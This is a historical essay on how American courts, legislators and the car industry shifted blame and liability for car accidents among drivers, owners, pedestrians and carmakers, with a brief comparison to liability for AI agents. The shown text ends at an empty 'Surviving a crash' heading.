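# How blame for car accidents shifted, and what that predicts for AI liability

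## Who could be made to pay when a car killed someone in 1905?

Since cars first appeared on American public roads in the 1890s, judges, legislators and the public have shifted responsibility for accidents several times, placing it on drivers, pedestrians, car owners, carmakers, insurers and road engineers. *Dangerous Instrumentality* (Jain, 2004) dates the first recorded American car death to 1899, in New York City. By 1930, cars were killing about 33,000 Americans a year, according to *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* (Gifford, 2018).

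Blame and liability have both shifted over that time, but not always together. Blame is the public or moral judgment of who caused a harm, and liability is the legal duty to pay for it. A company may have to pay for a harm that nobody blames it for, and a driver whom everyone blames may have no money. For accidents, the duty to pay comes mostly from tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. American judges made most of that law by comparing each new case with older ones, so the first car suits depended on whether a car was more like a wagon, a locomotive, a fierce dog or a stick of dynamite.

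### The death of Branch Lewis

At about 7 p.m. on September 25, 1905, children were skating and playing on Washington Street in Atlanta. Branch Lewis Jr., nine, watched them from the sidewalk, then started across the street, where a car struck and killed him. The driver, Percy Pybus, was nineteen and did not have the license that a city ordinance required. According to the family's complaint, he drove at a reckless speed, sounded no horn and did not slow down, although the children were in plain view from a great distance.

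Pybus had borrowed the car from Clinton Amorous, whose father, Martin, owned it. It was kept in a garage on North Pryor Street where John Toole and Edward Inman sold, rented and repaired automobiles. The dead boy's mother, Rosa Lewis, sued Martin Amorous, Toole and Inman for $20,000. She did not sue Pybus, most likely because a nineteen-year-old did not have $20,000. In *The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine*, a study of Florida's car law, Carpenter (1952) writes that careless drivers often could not pay, so injured people asked courts to extend old rules to owners who could.

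She would have had an easy case against Pybus. Negligence is liability for failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, and a reasonable person does not drive fast into a crowd of children. But Amorous and the garage owners had not been driving, so her lawyers argued that Pybus was their agent, someone acting on their behalf. If the court had agreed, the defendants would have had to pay for his carelessness under vicarious liability, which makes one person liable for another's wrong. An employer, for example, can be liable for an employee's carelessness without having done anything wrong.

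Her lawyers also argued that the car itself was dangerous. They described a large, heavy, fast and complicated machine, meant for public streets, which nobody should hand to a person without the age and experience to run it. They asked the court to class automobiles with ferocious animals. Lawyers call such things "dangerous instrumentalities", a category that also included guns and dynamite. Their keepers could face strict liability, which means liability for harm even if they took reasonable care. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay on the history of American liability, gives the example of a neighbor whose dog slips through a fence and damages a car, and who has to pay however well built the fence was.

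The court never had to consider another obstacle, the rule then common in American courts that injured people could recover nothing if their own carelessness had contributed to the accident. Jain cites a 1902 New York case in which a child was hurt while playing in the street and the court let the jury decide whether the parents had been negligent. The rule probably explains why the Lewis complaint carefully described where the boy had been standing and how visible he was. Most states later moved to comparative fault, which divides damages by each party's share of the fault. Under that rule, if a jury found a careless adult pedestrian 10 percent at fault and the driver 90 percent, the pedestrian would recover $18,000 of a $20,000 loss.

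### Why the court put the danger in the driver

The defendants filed a demurrer, a motion arguing that the plaintiff would have no claim even if every fact she alleged were true. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the suit, and the Court of Appeals of Georgia upheld the dismissal in November 1907. No jury heard the evidence, so the details above are mostly Rosa Lewis's allegations.

In *Lewis v. Amorous*, Judge Powell (1907) first rejected the agency argument. He reasoned that letting someone take your car does not make that person your agent, because agency comes from a contract, express or implied, and even an employee binds the employer only while doing the employer's work. He relied on cases about chauffeurs. In one, a car broke down on the way from Atlantic City to Philadelphia, and the owner left his driver to repair it and bring it on. While waiting for a ferry, the driver agreed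 to take someone about a mile back up the road, went too fast and hit a horse and buggy. The owner was not liable, because the side trip was not his business. The argument for holding the owner liable was even weaker in *Lewis*, because Pybus was not an employee.

Powell wrote that cars did not belong with "bad dogs, vicious bulls, evil-disposed mules, and the like". He considered them usually harmless until a person intervened, and said people should fear "the ferocity of those who drive them". He added that few of his colleagues had ever owned a car, but that some had ridden in one and knew how often cars failed to move at all.

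The remaining complaint was that the defendants had carelessly kept the car where an inexperienced youth could take it. Powell thought it absurd to require owners to chain a car down inside a garage. He held that even if the defendants had been careless, their carelessness was not the "proximate cause" of the death, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count, because a responsible person had come in between. Courts had sometimes made railroads pay when small children who knew no better hurt themselves playing on unguarded turntables, but Pybus was nineteen.

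The opinion's argument that cars are harmless at rest would also take loaded guns out of the category of specially dangerous things, where English judges had put them since 1816. Powell conceded that "in running, automobiles are dangerous machines". He seems to have been more sure that judges should not change the rule than that cars were safe. He pointed out that Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903 held a person who permitted the illegal use of a car responsible in certain instances, and that Georgia had passed nothing like it, so the old precedents would govern until it did.

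So the only person who could owe Rosa Lewis money was Pybus, whom she had not sued. A criminal court had already convicted him of involuntary manslaughter, but she got nothing from his conviction, and the men who might have had money were out of the case.

### States that made the owner pay

Georgia itself extended owners' liability within eight years. In *Griffin v. Russell* (Lumpkin, 1915), the state's supreme court heard the case of a woman who kept a car for her family's pleasure and whose minor son damaged another man's buggy while out driving with friends. Justice Lumpkin kept the old rule that an owner answers only for someone doing the owner's business, but he widened the meaning of "business". He noted that Jesus had not meant anything to do with money when he spoke of being about his Father's business. Lumpkin reasoned that a parent who buys a car to entertain the family makes that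 entertainment her business, so a child who drives it for that purpose is acting on her behalf.

He tested the idea by imagining fewer family members in the car. If the boy drove his sister, that was plainly a family use, and it remained one if she decided at the last minute to stay home and he went alone. Why, he asked, should that change if the boy took a friend in her place? Presiding Justice Evans agreed with the result because the plaintiff had alleged that the son was acting as his mother's chauffeur, but he did not accept that a parent must pay whenever a child fills the car with his own friends.

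This became known as the family-purpose rule, and courts divided sharply over it. In *Arkin v. Page* (1919), the Illinois Supreme Court called the decisions "directly contrary" to one another. Judges who adopted the rule were fairly open about their motives. Carpenter quotes a 1918 Tennessee court that put practical justice between the parties ahead of preserving "some esoteric theory" of agency. The rule would probably not have helped Rosa Lewis, because Pybus was a friend of the owner's son, not a member of the family, and Lumpkin distinguished providing a car for the family from lending one.

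The Supreme Court of Florida went further in *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), on a theory Powell had rejected. A cashier named Barrow used his company's car for trips to the bank. While driving it in Pensacola on a private errand for a young woman he often drove to work, he hit a man on a motorcycle. On Powell's reasoning the company would have owed nothing, since the errand was not company business. The Florida court upheld a $7,500 verdict against the company by three votes to two.

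The majority agreed with Georgia about cars at rest, calling a car in a garage, a locomotive in its shed and a streetcar in its barn "almost as harmless as canary birds". But this case involved a moving car, and the majority held that a car in motion on a public road was a dangerous instrumentality. An owner who entrusted it to someone else was therefore liable for that person's negligence, just as a railroad was liable for the negligence of a locomotive's crew.

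The court used death figures to show that cars were dangerous. Xenophon Huddy, who wrote the standard treatise on automobile law (Powell had cited it), called it a mistake to think of cars as dangerous machines. His first edition supported this with figures from Chicago, where the coroner counted 3,482 deaths in 1905, five of them caused by cars. Later editions repeated the conclusion but dropped the figures. In 1919, cars killed 420 people in the county that includes Chicago, and railroads killed 208. The court also pointed out that Florida's legislature had required registration, brakes, lights and speed limits because cars were dangerous. The majority held that it made no sense to treat cars as dangerous when regulating them and as harmless when an injured person sued.

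Justice Ellis, dissenting, did not really dispute any of this. He wrote that there might be good reasons to make owners pay, but that the legislature, not the court, should act on them. He also objected that the parties had tried the case on whether Barrow was doing the company's work.

The two courts largely agreed on the facts, and both thought a moving car could kill and an idle one could not. They disagreed about whether the danger began when the driver drove badly or when the owner handed over the car. Evidence about cars could not settle that question, though the rising number of deaths clearly made Florida's answer easier to give.

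Florida's "dangerous instrumentality" doctrine made a car's owner pay for the driver's negligence, whether or not the owner had been careless. This was much milder than the strict liability its name suggests. Carpenter found no case in which the Florida court let a plaintiff win without proving that the driver had been negligent, and called the name "somewhat of a misnomer". A federal court in Florida used a better label, "strict vicarious liability", in *John Morrell & Co. v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2008). The Florida court wavered over how far the doctrine went. It confined the rule to employers and principals in the mid-1920s, extended it in 1931 to an owner who had lent a car to a stranger for nothing, and applied it to a car rental company in 1947.

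No other state's courts followed. In Mississippi in 1925, the plaintiff in *Vicksburg Gas Co. v. Ferguson* again compared cars to ferocious animals and dynamite, and lost. Legislatures were more willing to hold owners liable. By 1952, according to Carpenter, New York, California, Iowa, Michigan, Idaho and the District of Columbia had statutes with the same or a similar effect. New York's made the owner liable for the negligence of anyone driving with the owner's permission, "express or implied", whether or not the trip was for the owner's business.

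Under rules like these, Rosa Lewis would have had a real but uncertain case against Martin Amorous. He had let his son use the car, and the son had lent it to Pybus, so a court would have had to decide whether the father had implicitly agreed to the loan. Even an owner who lost in court might not have been able to pay. Gifford reports that few car owners of the 1930s could have compensated a badly injured person out of their own pockets, and that only 27 percent of registered cars had liability insurance in 1929.

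### Reaching the company that built the car

Nobody in the Lewis case sued the maker of the car. The plaintiff had no complaint about how the car worked, and if she had, the law would almost certainly have barred her claim. English and American courts had long required privity, a direct contract between the injured person and the manufacturer. The usual authority was *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English decision of 1842. The driver of a mail coach that broke down could recover nothing from the contractor who had supplied it, because they had no contract with each other.

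The rule did limited harm when people bought goods from the craftsman who made them. But car factories sold to dealers, who sold to the public, so the customer had a contract with the dealer and none with the company that built the car.

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer in Schenectady, New York. He was traveling at eight miles an hour when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel ready-made from another firm, which had supplied it with 80,000 wheels without earlier trouble of this kind. Buick had not tested the wheel, though a reasonable inspection could have found the bad wood.

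New York's highest court already allowed an exception to privity for things that were dangerous by nature. The exception began with a case against a seller who had put the wrong label on a jar of poison. Buick argued that it covered only things whose ordinary function is to injure, such as poisons, explosives and weapons. Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, replied that the court had already applied it to a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. As he restated the exception, a maker must build a thing carefully, even for people with whom it has no contract, if the thing is reasonably certain to endanger life when negligently made and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again.

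Cardozo observed that under the old rule Buick owed a duty of care only to the dealer, the one person almost sure not to use the car. He wrote that precedents from "the days of travel by stage coach" did not fit modern travel. He held that the duty to protect life did not come from contract alone, and the court put "its source in the law."

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, objecting that no earlier New York case had gone so far. But other states adopted Cardozo's view over the following decades, and Gifford treats the decision as a clear example of a new technology forcing a change in tort law.

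The change was limited. Cardozo had not made carmakers strictly liable, so MacPherson had to prove negligence, and the bad wheel in his case had caused the accident. Suits over crashworthiness, a car's ability to protect people in a crash that began for some other reason, did not succeed until the late 1960s. The decision also would not have helped in Branch Lewis's case, because no one alleged that the car that killed him was defective.

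### The car as an ordinary object

Jain thinks this last point was the real failure of early car law. Once judges had decided that a car was an ordinary object, harmful only when someone drove it badly, they stopped considering its design and blamed every injury on a careless person, whether a driver, a child, or a mother who had let her child out. On Jain's reading, *Lewis* denied bystanders a claim against the owner, *MacPherson* gave buyers a claim over parts that failed, and neither gave people in the street a claim over a car that worked as designed.

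Car design was open to discussion at the time. By 1909 an inventor named L. C. Noble had patented a fender with a scoop that dropped automatically if the fender failed to pick up the person it hit. When cases about design finally reached the courts, they went as one would expect from Jain's argument. In *Hatch v. Ford* (1958), a six-year-old walked into a parked car and lost an eye to a radiator ornament that stuck out nine inches. In *Kahn v. Chrysler* (1963), a seven-year-old rode his bicycle into the tail fin of a parked Dodge. Neither case had a driver to blame, but both courts still ruled for the carmaker. California even had a statute against protruding ornaments, but the *Hatch* court interpreted it as covering only cars in operation, not parked ones.

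The states that made owners liable offer a rough test of how much of this follows from calling the car an ordinary object, and the result is mixed. Jain's summary, that a bystander had no claim against an owner who was not driving, is too broad. Jain mentions Florida as the exception in a note, but statutes in New York, California and elsewhere, together with the family-purpose rule, gave many bystanders that claim.

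Florida poses a harder problem for Jain's suggestion that the costs of injury might have fallen very differently if courts had looked for precedents in steamships and railways instead of horses and carriages. The Supreme Court of Florida did look to railways. It classed the car with the locomotive and the streetcar, and explicitly rejected the "ordinary object" view. This let bystanders sue the owner as well as the driver for the same careless driving, but gave them no claim over the car's design, because the doctrine still required a negligent driver and did not extend liability beyond the owner.

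Jain could fairly answer that Florida adopted only a weaker version. No state made owners strictly liable for every injury, as the keeper of a tiger might be. If one had, owners would have had a reason to care what the front of a car did to a child, and perhaps to buy a different car. Jain is careful not to claim that wider liability would have produced safer cars.

The early cases support a narrower claim than Jain's full argument. How judges and legislators classified the car strongly affected whether anyone besides the driver would pay. It had much less effect on whether a court would examine the car's design, because under nearly every available rule, including Florida's, courts first asked which person had been careless.

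The same opening question has come up with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. Courts will have to decide whether an agent is more like a product, a tool or an employee. Software has mostly escaped American tort law so far, and Hyperdimensional expects AI to end that whether or not legislatures act. Powell's argument will be harder to apply to AI agents. It relied on the fact that a car did little until somebody drove it, but an agent may take a long series of steps that no person chose.

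## How did street deaths become the pedestrian's fault?

When Branch Lewis stepped off the sidewalk in 1905, he had as much right to the road as the driver who hit him. Under the common law, anyone could use a public street, on foot or on wheels, so long as they did not endanger or obstruct others. The historian Peter Norton has written the main account of how Americans gave up that idea. His *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes a 1926 traffic survey that found no law in Chicago keeping pedestrians off any part of any street. New York's highest court observed in 1913 that the size and weight of cars could make them a serious danger, which put most of the duty of care on drivers. In 1923, a New York City traffic judge said nobody had an inherent right to drive, because the state granted driving as a privilege and could withdraw it.

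Juries mostly blamed drivers. A safety expert complained in 1923 that the average juror wanted to make the car's owner pay, whoever had caused the accident. (He probably meant owners who were driving, since many states still didn't hold absent owners liable.) *The New York Times* argued in 1920 that people on foot had no legal or moral obligation to take all possible care, and that drivers had a greater obligation. Police tended to blame drivers too.

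People had good reason to be angry about traffic deaths. Norton (2007) estimates in *Street Rivals* that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times the toll of the previous decade. In cities, about three in four of the dead were pedestrians. About half of the pedestrians killed were children, according to a University of Virginia press release on his research (2006). Cities put up monuments to them, much like war memorials.

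The obvious remedy was to slow the cars down. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles an hour. Indiana's limit started at eight and had only reached ten by 1919. Police could hardly enforce such low limits, so some people proposed governors, devices that would stop a car from going faster than a set speed. The magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs in the mid-1920s and found 318 in favor of compulsory governors and 161 opposed, though the limits they suggested averaged about 35 miles an hour.

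### Cincinnati votes on a speed limiter

Cincinnati came close to requiring speed governors on cars. In June 1922 a committee there began collecting signatures for an ordinance under which every car in the city would carry a governor that shut off the engine above 25 miles an hour. A lawyer named Eli Frankenstein chaired the committee, whose other members included a letter carrier, two railroad men and the president of a rubber company. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* traces its whole budget, $1,392.66, to one donor, a manufacturer named Walter Pentlarge. In 1915 Pentlarge had hit a four-year-old boy who ran into the street. The authorities ruled the boy, who was only slightly hurt, at fault.

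About 42,000 people signed, more than a tenth of the city's population. Public anger was high that autumn. The War on Cars' *The Creation of America's Car Culture*, a podcast episode made with Norton, describes how a thief in a stolen car killed Marietta O'Donnell, a twenty-year-old singer, as she waited for a trolley after church. Some 2,000 people surrounded the car and threatened to kill the thief, until a policeman drew a revolver.

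The Cincinnati Automobile Club led the campaign against the ordinance. It wrote to every car owner in the city and bought full-page newspaper advertisements that portrayed the speed governor as a wall cutting Cincinnati off from the rest of the country. Opponents also pointed out, fairly, that a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill at any speed. On election day the club's leader posted 400 people at the polls to press voters to reject the measure. Cincinnati Magazine reports that the opponents spent $7,365.50, given by 2,200 donors, while the podcast says the club raised $10,000. By either figure, they had at least five times the money of Pentlarge's committee.

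On November 6, 1923, the ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, according to Cincinnati Magazine. 99% Invisible's radio program *The Modern Moloch* gives slightly lower figures for both sides. Three times as many people had signed the petition as voted for the measure. The campaign may explain some of that gap, and some of the signatures may have been invalid. Norton told the program that he could not swear they all belonged to real people. But the size of the defeat is hard to reconcile with any account in which city people simply opposed cars. The Chamber of Commerce predictably opposed the speed governor, but so did the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council.

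The vote still frightened the car industry. Speed was a car's main advantage over a streetcar, and a large city had just voted on whether to take it away. Automobile and American Life (2009), in a review of Norton's book, notes that sales also dipped in 1923 and 1924. Until then, the industry's clubs, dealers and manufacturers, which had begun calling themselves "motordom", had mostly supported local safety campaigns. Norton argues that the industry concluded it could no longer treat safety as a matter of restraining cars, and that it needed people to accept that streets were for cars and pedestrians had to look after themselves.

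As early as 1920, Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned that bad publicity about deaths would lead to "almost unbearable restrictions", and said people had to learn that streets were made for vehicles. Blaming accidents on recklessness rather than fast cars helped the trade, because the reckless person could as easily be a pedestrian as a driver.

### The jaywalker

A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jaywalker" was at first someone who did not know how to walk in a city. In a 1911 Kansas City cartoon, jaywalkers annoy other pedestrians by wandering about the sidewalk and stopping to look at things. But drivers were already using the word to blame pedestrians by 1909, when the *Chicago Tribune* reported chauffeurs' complaints that their "joy riding" would hurt nobody if there were less jaywalking. When New York's police commissioner applied the word in 1915 to anyone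 who crossed in the middle of a block, the *Times* called it "a truly shocking name".

The public learned the word mostly from safety campaigns. Local safety councils, affiliates of the National Safety Council, ran "safety weeks" with parades and posters, usually backed by motor clubs and dealers. In Syracuse in 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus shouted at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled people off the street into mock outdoor courtrooms and lectured them before a crowd. In Grand Rapids in 1921, the safety council stationed Boy Scouts on corners to hand offenders cards with the message that cutting corners had been fine in the days of horses but was now dangerous. New York's campaigners gave out 600,000 cards and, in one parade, had a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bump a clown from behind.

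The same safety weeks also featured floats that depicted cars as demons and posters of mothers holding dead children. The reformers who ran them wanted fewer deaths and were willing to scold anyone, while motordom encouraged the scolding of pedestrians.

Campaigners had a model for this in factory safety posters, which featured Otto Nobetter, a fool who injured himself every week through his own carelessness. The posters appeared as new workers' compensation laws were making employers pay for injuries at work, and employers used them to put some of the blame back on workers.

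The newspaper campaign was much more clearly the industry's own. In 1923 the Chicago Motor Club began buying space in the *Tribune* for "Traffic Talks", which claimed that reckless pedestrians caused almost 90 percent of collisions between cars and people. George Graham, a manufacturer active in the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, then found a way to spread this message nationally without buying advertisements. The Chamber sent newspapers blank accident forms for reporters to fill in, used the completed forms to decide who was at fault, and sent statistics back for the papers to print. Before the first completed forms came in, Graham had already announced that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault.

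Norton searched five large newspapers and found 124 uses of "jaywalker" and its variants in 1924 alone, against 119 articles in all the years up to 1922. The increase fits his view that the industry changed the coverage, but safety weeks were also spreading the word, and the count doesn't show how much each contributed. Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, wrote in November 1924 that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of accidents, and he suspected "a smoke screen, to hide motordom's own shortcomings".

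Safety teaching then spread to schools. By the late 1920s the American Automobile Association (AAA), the national federation of motor clubs, led the country in classroom safety teaching, and lessons for young drivers followed after 1930. In Detroit in 1925, 1,300 schoolchildren watched a student jury convict a twelve-year-old of jaywalking and sentence him to a week of washing blackboards.

### Why ridicule worked better than arrest

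Laws against jaywalking were older than the industry's campaign, and they had mostly failed. Hill (2025), in *Walk*, an interview with Norton, dates the ordinances in Minneapolis and Boston to 1910 or earlier and Kansas City's to 1912. Cincinnati passed one in 1917. Cincinnati Magazine's *Cincinnati Surrendered To The Automobile When Jaywalking Was Outlawed* reports that police arrested a woman for hitting the officer who grabbed her arm as she crossed diagonally, and that a patrolman lectured former president Taft when he was home on a visit. The city had not painted the crosswalks it required people to use. When a newspaper sent a twelve-year-old to jaywalk as blatantly as he could, he did it in five places and received one polite reprimand.

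Arresting pedestrians for something nearly everyone did made people angry, and it put the rule in front of judges who disliked it. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet ordinance that required pedestrians to use crosswalks or cross at right angles. In Kansas City, women hit policemen with their parasols, and the police eased enforcement.

Los Angeles got around both problems. Car interests dominated the Los Angeles Traffic Commission, a private group that also included streetcar companies. Its president, Paul Hoffman, was Studebaker's top salesman in the region. In 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to write a traffic code. The War on Cars notes that McClintock had earlier criticized cars for filling the streets on behalf of a wealthy minority, and it attributes his change of mind to a lack of money. That may be right, but he kept some of his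 old views. He had argued against downtown parking before he met Hoffman, and his code proposed banning it during rush hour.

The code took effect in January 1925. Downtown pedestrians had to keep to crosswalks and obey signals, and where there was no signal they could raise a hand to stop traffic. E. B. Lefferts of the Automobile Club of Southern California had the job of getting people to comply. He persuaded the city to delay enforcement and publicized the rules in the meantime, including through talks on every radio station every night for a week. Then he asked the police to blow a whistle at jaywalkers instead of arresting them. Lefferts described the offender returning to the curb "shamefacedly" in front of an amused crowd.

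This worked partly because a whistle produced no court case, so no judge could throw the rule out. Embarrassing one person also taught everyone watching, and ridicule is hard to resist on principle. The code also gave pedestrians a signal that told them when to go and a right to cross at the corner. Lefferts admitted that he had an easy audience in a city that was already "motor-minded". Once people had the habit, the police started making arrests, and a reporter who visited the following winter found pedestrians obeying the lights.

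It is less clear that the code made anyone safer. According to The War on Cars, drivers in Los Angeles killed more people in the seven months after the city adopted the code than in the same months a year earlier. Traffic was growing, so the increase does not show that the code did harm. The right to stop a car by raising a hand had little effect. The *Los Angeles Times* observed that nobody got hurt using it because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop.

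### The model ordinance

The Los Angeles code became the basis of a national one. Herbert Hoover's Commerce Department had convened a National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, and in 1927 and 1928 a committee of the conference drafted an ordinance for any city to copy. The conference's *Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance* (1930) requires drivers to yield to pedestrians in a crosswalk, marked or unmarked, unless a signal or an officer is directing traffic. Pedestrians crossing anywhere else must yield to vehicles. Both must still take due care. A stricter clause, which banned pedestrians from crossing against a red light or between neighboring signals, was optional and recommended only where public opinion would support it.

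Eleven associations helped organize and pay for the conference, including AAA, the carmakers' Chamber, the rubber manufacturers and the taxicab owners, but also the National Safety Council, the street railways and two groups of insurers. The Automobile Club of Southern California did much of the staff work. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce's *25 High Points of the Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance* records that the carmakers' directors endorsed the ordinance in September 1928 and urged every city to adopt it. A 1929 newspaper item, *Unified Rules*, reported that more than 3,000 municipalities had received copies and that motor clubs were campaigning for it locally. By late 1930, Norton told Hill, 23 cities outside California had adopted all or part of it, and New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin had put versions into state law.

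The yielding rule also mattered in court, because most states still had the old rule against paying careless victims. A driver who hit someone in the middle of a block could now argue that the victim had broken a traffic law. If the jury agreed that this was careless and had helped cause the accident, the victim got nothing. A shift in blame over jaywalking could therefore change liability almost directly, unlike in most of the owners' cases.

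### People who fought back

Many people objected. One Michigan couple crossed streets everywhere except at the crosswalks and collected about fifteen warning cards from Boy Scouts. A Detroit judge ran for reelection in 1922 on the pedestrian's right to the street. Chicago's coroner, Oscar Wolff, blamed speeding and joined the police chief in a "war on speed", and Hayes's motor club accused Wolff of neglecting his duty.

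Critics also tried to turn the insult against drivers. A St. Louis man complained in 1922 that talk of jaywalkers was meant "to console jay drivers", and the *Washington Post* used the term "jay driver" the next year. AAA, which was willing to see the worst drivers mocked, held a contest to name them and gave the $25 prize to "flivverboob". Neither word lasted. Norton suggests that "jay driver" lacked a sponsor with motordom's resources and did not really fit, because people might think a driver cruel or arrogant, but few thought of the owner of a powerful new machine as a yokel.

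The dispute reached inside city governments. In 1925 Washington appointed an AAA executive, M. O. Eldridge, as its traffic director, and he made "jaywalker" an official term. While Eldridge was on vacation, his deputy, I. C. Moller, told reporters that the job was to protect people in the street, not humiliate them. When Eldridge returned, he dropped the word but ordered arrests. Of the 83 people arrested, 45 came to court. The judge found them all guilty, enrolled them in a "Careful Walkers' Club" and let them go.

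According to Norton, by 1930 most people accepted that a pedestrian who held up traffic was a jaywalker, even though many of them still jaywalked.

### How much of this was the car industry's doing?

Norton's answer explains most of the change. He writes that automotive interests brought it about deliberately, and that it was not a natural evolution, the choice of a majority or the result of a free market. He has good evidence of intent, because Hayes, Graham and Lefferts explained in public what they were doing. It is harder to tell whether their efforts caused the change, and at least three other explanations are possible.

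Police and reformers blamed pedestrians before the car industry did. Kansas City and Cincinnati had outlawed jaywalking years before the 1923 vote alarmed the industry, and in January 1916 the *Cincinnati Post* was mocking jaywalkers and praising the "extreme care" of drivers. Norton (2008) acknowledges in *Fighting Traffic* that street railways sometimes wanted stricter control of pedestrians too. Some of these people had commercial motives, but many just wanted order or fewer dead children, and would probably have introduced crosswalks and signals without carmakers' help.

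Car ownership was also rising quickly. Ford sold 15.5 million Model Ts in nineteen years, and some historians, such as Scott Bottles in a study of Los Angeles, argue that the public chose the car and streets changed to suit it. Norton replies that most city families still had no car when the rules changed. This weakens the ownership explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the vote in Cincinnati suggests that many people without cars did not want cars slowed down, perhaps because they hoped to buy one.

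The third explanation is the danger itself. Fast cars endangered children whoever was to blame, so parents had good reason to teach children to stay out of the road. This probably explains much of the change in behavior, but it doesn't explain the change in blame. People could have responded to the same danger by insisting that drivers slow down, and before 1923 many did.

Other countries offer a rough check. Britain never made it a general offense to cross mid-block, and cars filled its main streets anyway, so a jaywalking law cannot have been necessary for that. But the outcome was not fixed. Norton told Hill that drivers had priority on most Dutch urban streets in 1970, and that by 1990 the Dutch had ended or reversed that priority on a very large share of them.

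A weaker version of Norton's thesis seems safer. The industry had a national organization, which pedestrians lacked, so it could supply the statistics, pay for the experts and send the same ordinance to thousands of towns. Without that, the local rules might well have stayed as patchy and as widely ignored as they were in 1917. But the industry did not invent the word or the rule, and its advertising did not create the danger of fast traffic out of nothing.

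### Repeal

Several governments have recently relaxed or repealed their jaywalking laws. Since March 2021, police in Virginia have not been allowed to stop someone just for jaywalking. Since January 2023, police in California have been allowed to do so only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. New York City's repeal became law in October 2024. The arguments were mostly about policing. Mercedes Narcisse, who sponsored the New York measure, said that 92 percent of the previous year's jaywalking tickets had gone to Black and Latino people.

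It is hard to tell how repealing jaywalking laws has affected safety. Drivers killed about 4,100 pedestrians in the United States in 2009, about 7,500 in 2022 and about 7,100 in 2024. Most of that rise came before the first repeal, when jaywalking was still illegal nearly everywhere, so we can learn little about the laws' effect by simply comparing deaths before and after repeal.

The repeals removed the police stop or the fine, but pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk must still generally yield to cars, much as the drafters of 1928 proposed, and a driver's lawyer can still raise the point in court. Crossing outside a crosswalk also still affects blame. After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the police mentioned in their first statements that she had been walking outside the crosswalk.

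## Why was the driver blamed for decades while the car's design was not?

By the 1950s fewer Americans were dying on foot in cities, and more were dying in cars on country roads, often without hitting another vehicle. Safety officials had blamed pedestrians' deaths on jaywalking, and they similarly blamed these deaths on bad driving.

The doctrine behind this explanation had a slogan, "the three E's", for engineering, education and enforcement. It grew out of conferences that Herbert Hoover convened in the 1920s. UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, summarizing Norton, dates the approach from the 1920s to the 1960s. Education meant teaching people to drive carefully, and enforcement meant punishing those who did not. Engineering could have included the design of cars, but in practice it meant the design of roads.

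### Who paid for the safety campaigns

In 1937 the car industry and its suppliers set up the Automotive Safety Foundation to coordinate their safety work. *RSF Historical Highlights*, a timeline from its successor, the Roadway Safety Foundation, mentions grants to the National Education Association and the 4-H Clubs. It also credits the Automotive Safety Foundation with the idea for President Truman's 1946 highway safety conference, which adopted the "Action Program" that states and cities followed for the next two decades.

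In 1954 President Eisenhower created a President's Committee for Traffic Safety in a letter to the head of General Motors. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Changing Federal Role* (2024) retells an account of the committee by Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who became the safety groups' fiercest critic. By his account, the committee's two senior staff worked in government offices and gave orders to civil servants, but a private organization paid them, mostly with money from the Automotive Safety Foundation and an institute that insurers had founded. A former director told Nader that the members "never want to talk about the vehicle".

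Nader accused the National Safety Council, which published slogans and predicted the death toll before every holiday, of never differing with the carmakers. The council replied that industry money made up about 14 percent of the $2.96 million it spent on traffic safety in 1965, and that only 13 of its 201 board members worked for carmakers. It also listed articles and speeches on vehicle design going back to 1924. These are fair points, and they make it hard to believe that the industry simply bought the council. But when a New York State committee asked it in 1958 to rate the safety features of cars, the council answered that this would be against its policy.

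### What an accident report could show

*Are You As Safe As Your Car?*, a newspaper column by a safety educator at New York University, blamed faulty drivers and pedestrians for nine-tenths of all accidents. Other campaigners said 80 percent. A federal advisory committee reported in 1968 that critics had repeatedly challenged safety organizations to produce evidence for that figure, and that the organizations had ignored them (quoted in the Harvard Crimson, *Report by Traffic Safety Commission Doubts Traditional 'Causes' of Accidents*).

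The limited evidence about crashes came mostly from the police, who investigated to find out who had broken the law. At a 1966 symposium, published as the Eno Foundation's *Traffic Safety* (1967), an audience member suggested that this purpose made police records a poor tool for research. B. J. Campbell, who ran accident research at Cornell's aeronautical laboratory, agreed. He said the states had built the system to determine fault, "implying human fault". The system did not do even that very well, because a driver who had fallen asleep and killed someone was unlikely to admit it to the police.

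Faults in the car were harder to find than driver errors. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Federal Role in Highway Safety* (2024) summarizes a 1959 report to Congress in which the federal Bureau of Public Roads doubted that drivers caused nine in ten accidents. The Bureau thought cars seemed to cause few accidents partly because the crash often destroyed the evidence or left it out of reach. A form that asked which driver had erred therefore produced a large count of driver errors, which safety groups cited as proof that drivers were the problem.

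Commerce Secretary John Connor, a former director of General Motors, also traced the belief to legal liability. If a court has to find someone negligent before anyone can collect damages, people will tend to blame accidents on negligence. Connor noted that the bureau had tested one consequence of the belief, that a small group of bad drivers caused most accidents. It found that the people who had accidents were almost entirely different each year, so taking the repeat offenders off the road would hardly have changed the next year's total.

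The 1968 committee suggested that the doctrine was also comforting, because if "the gods of the highway punish only those who behave badly", a careful driver has nothing to fear.

### Surviving a crash

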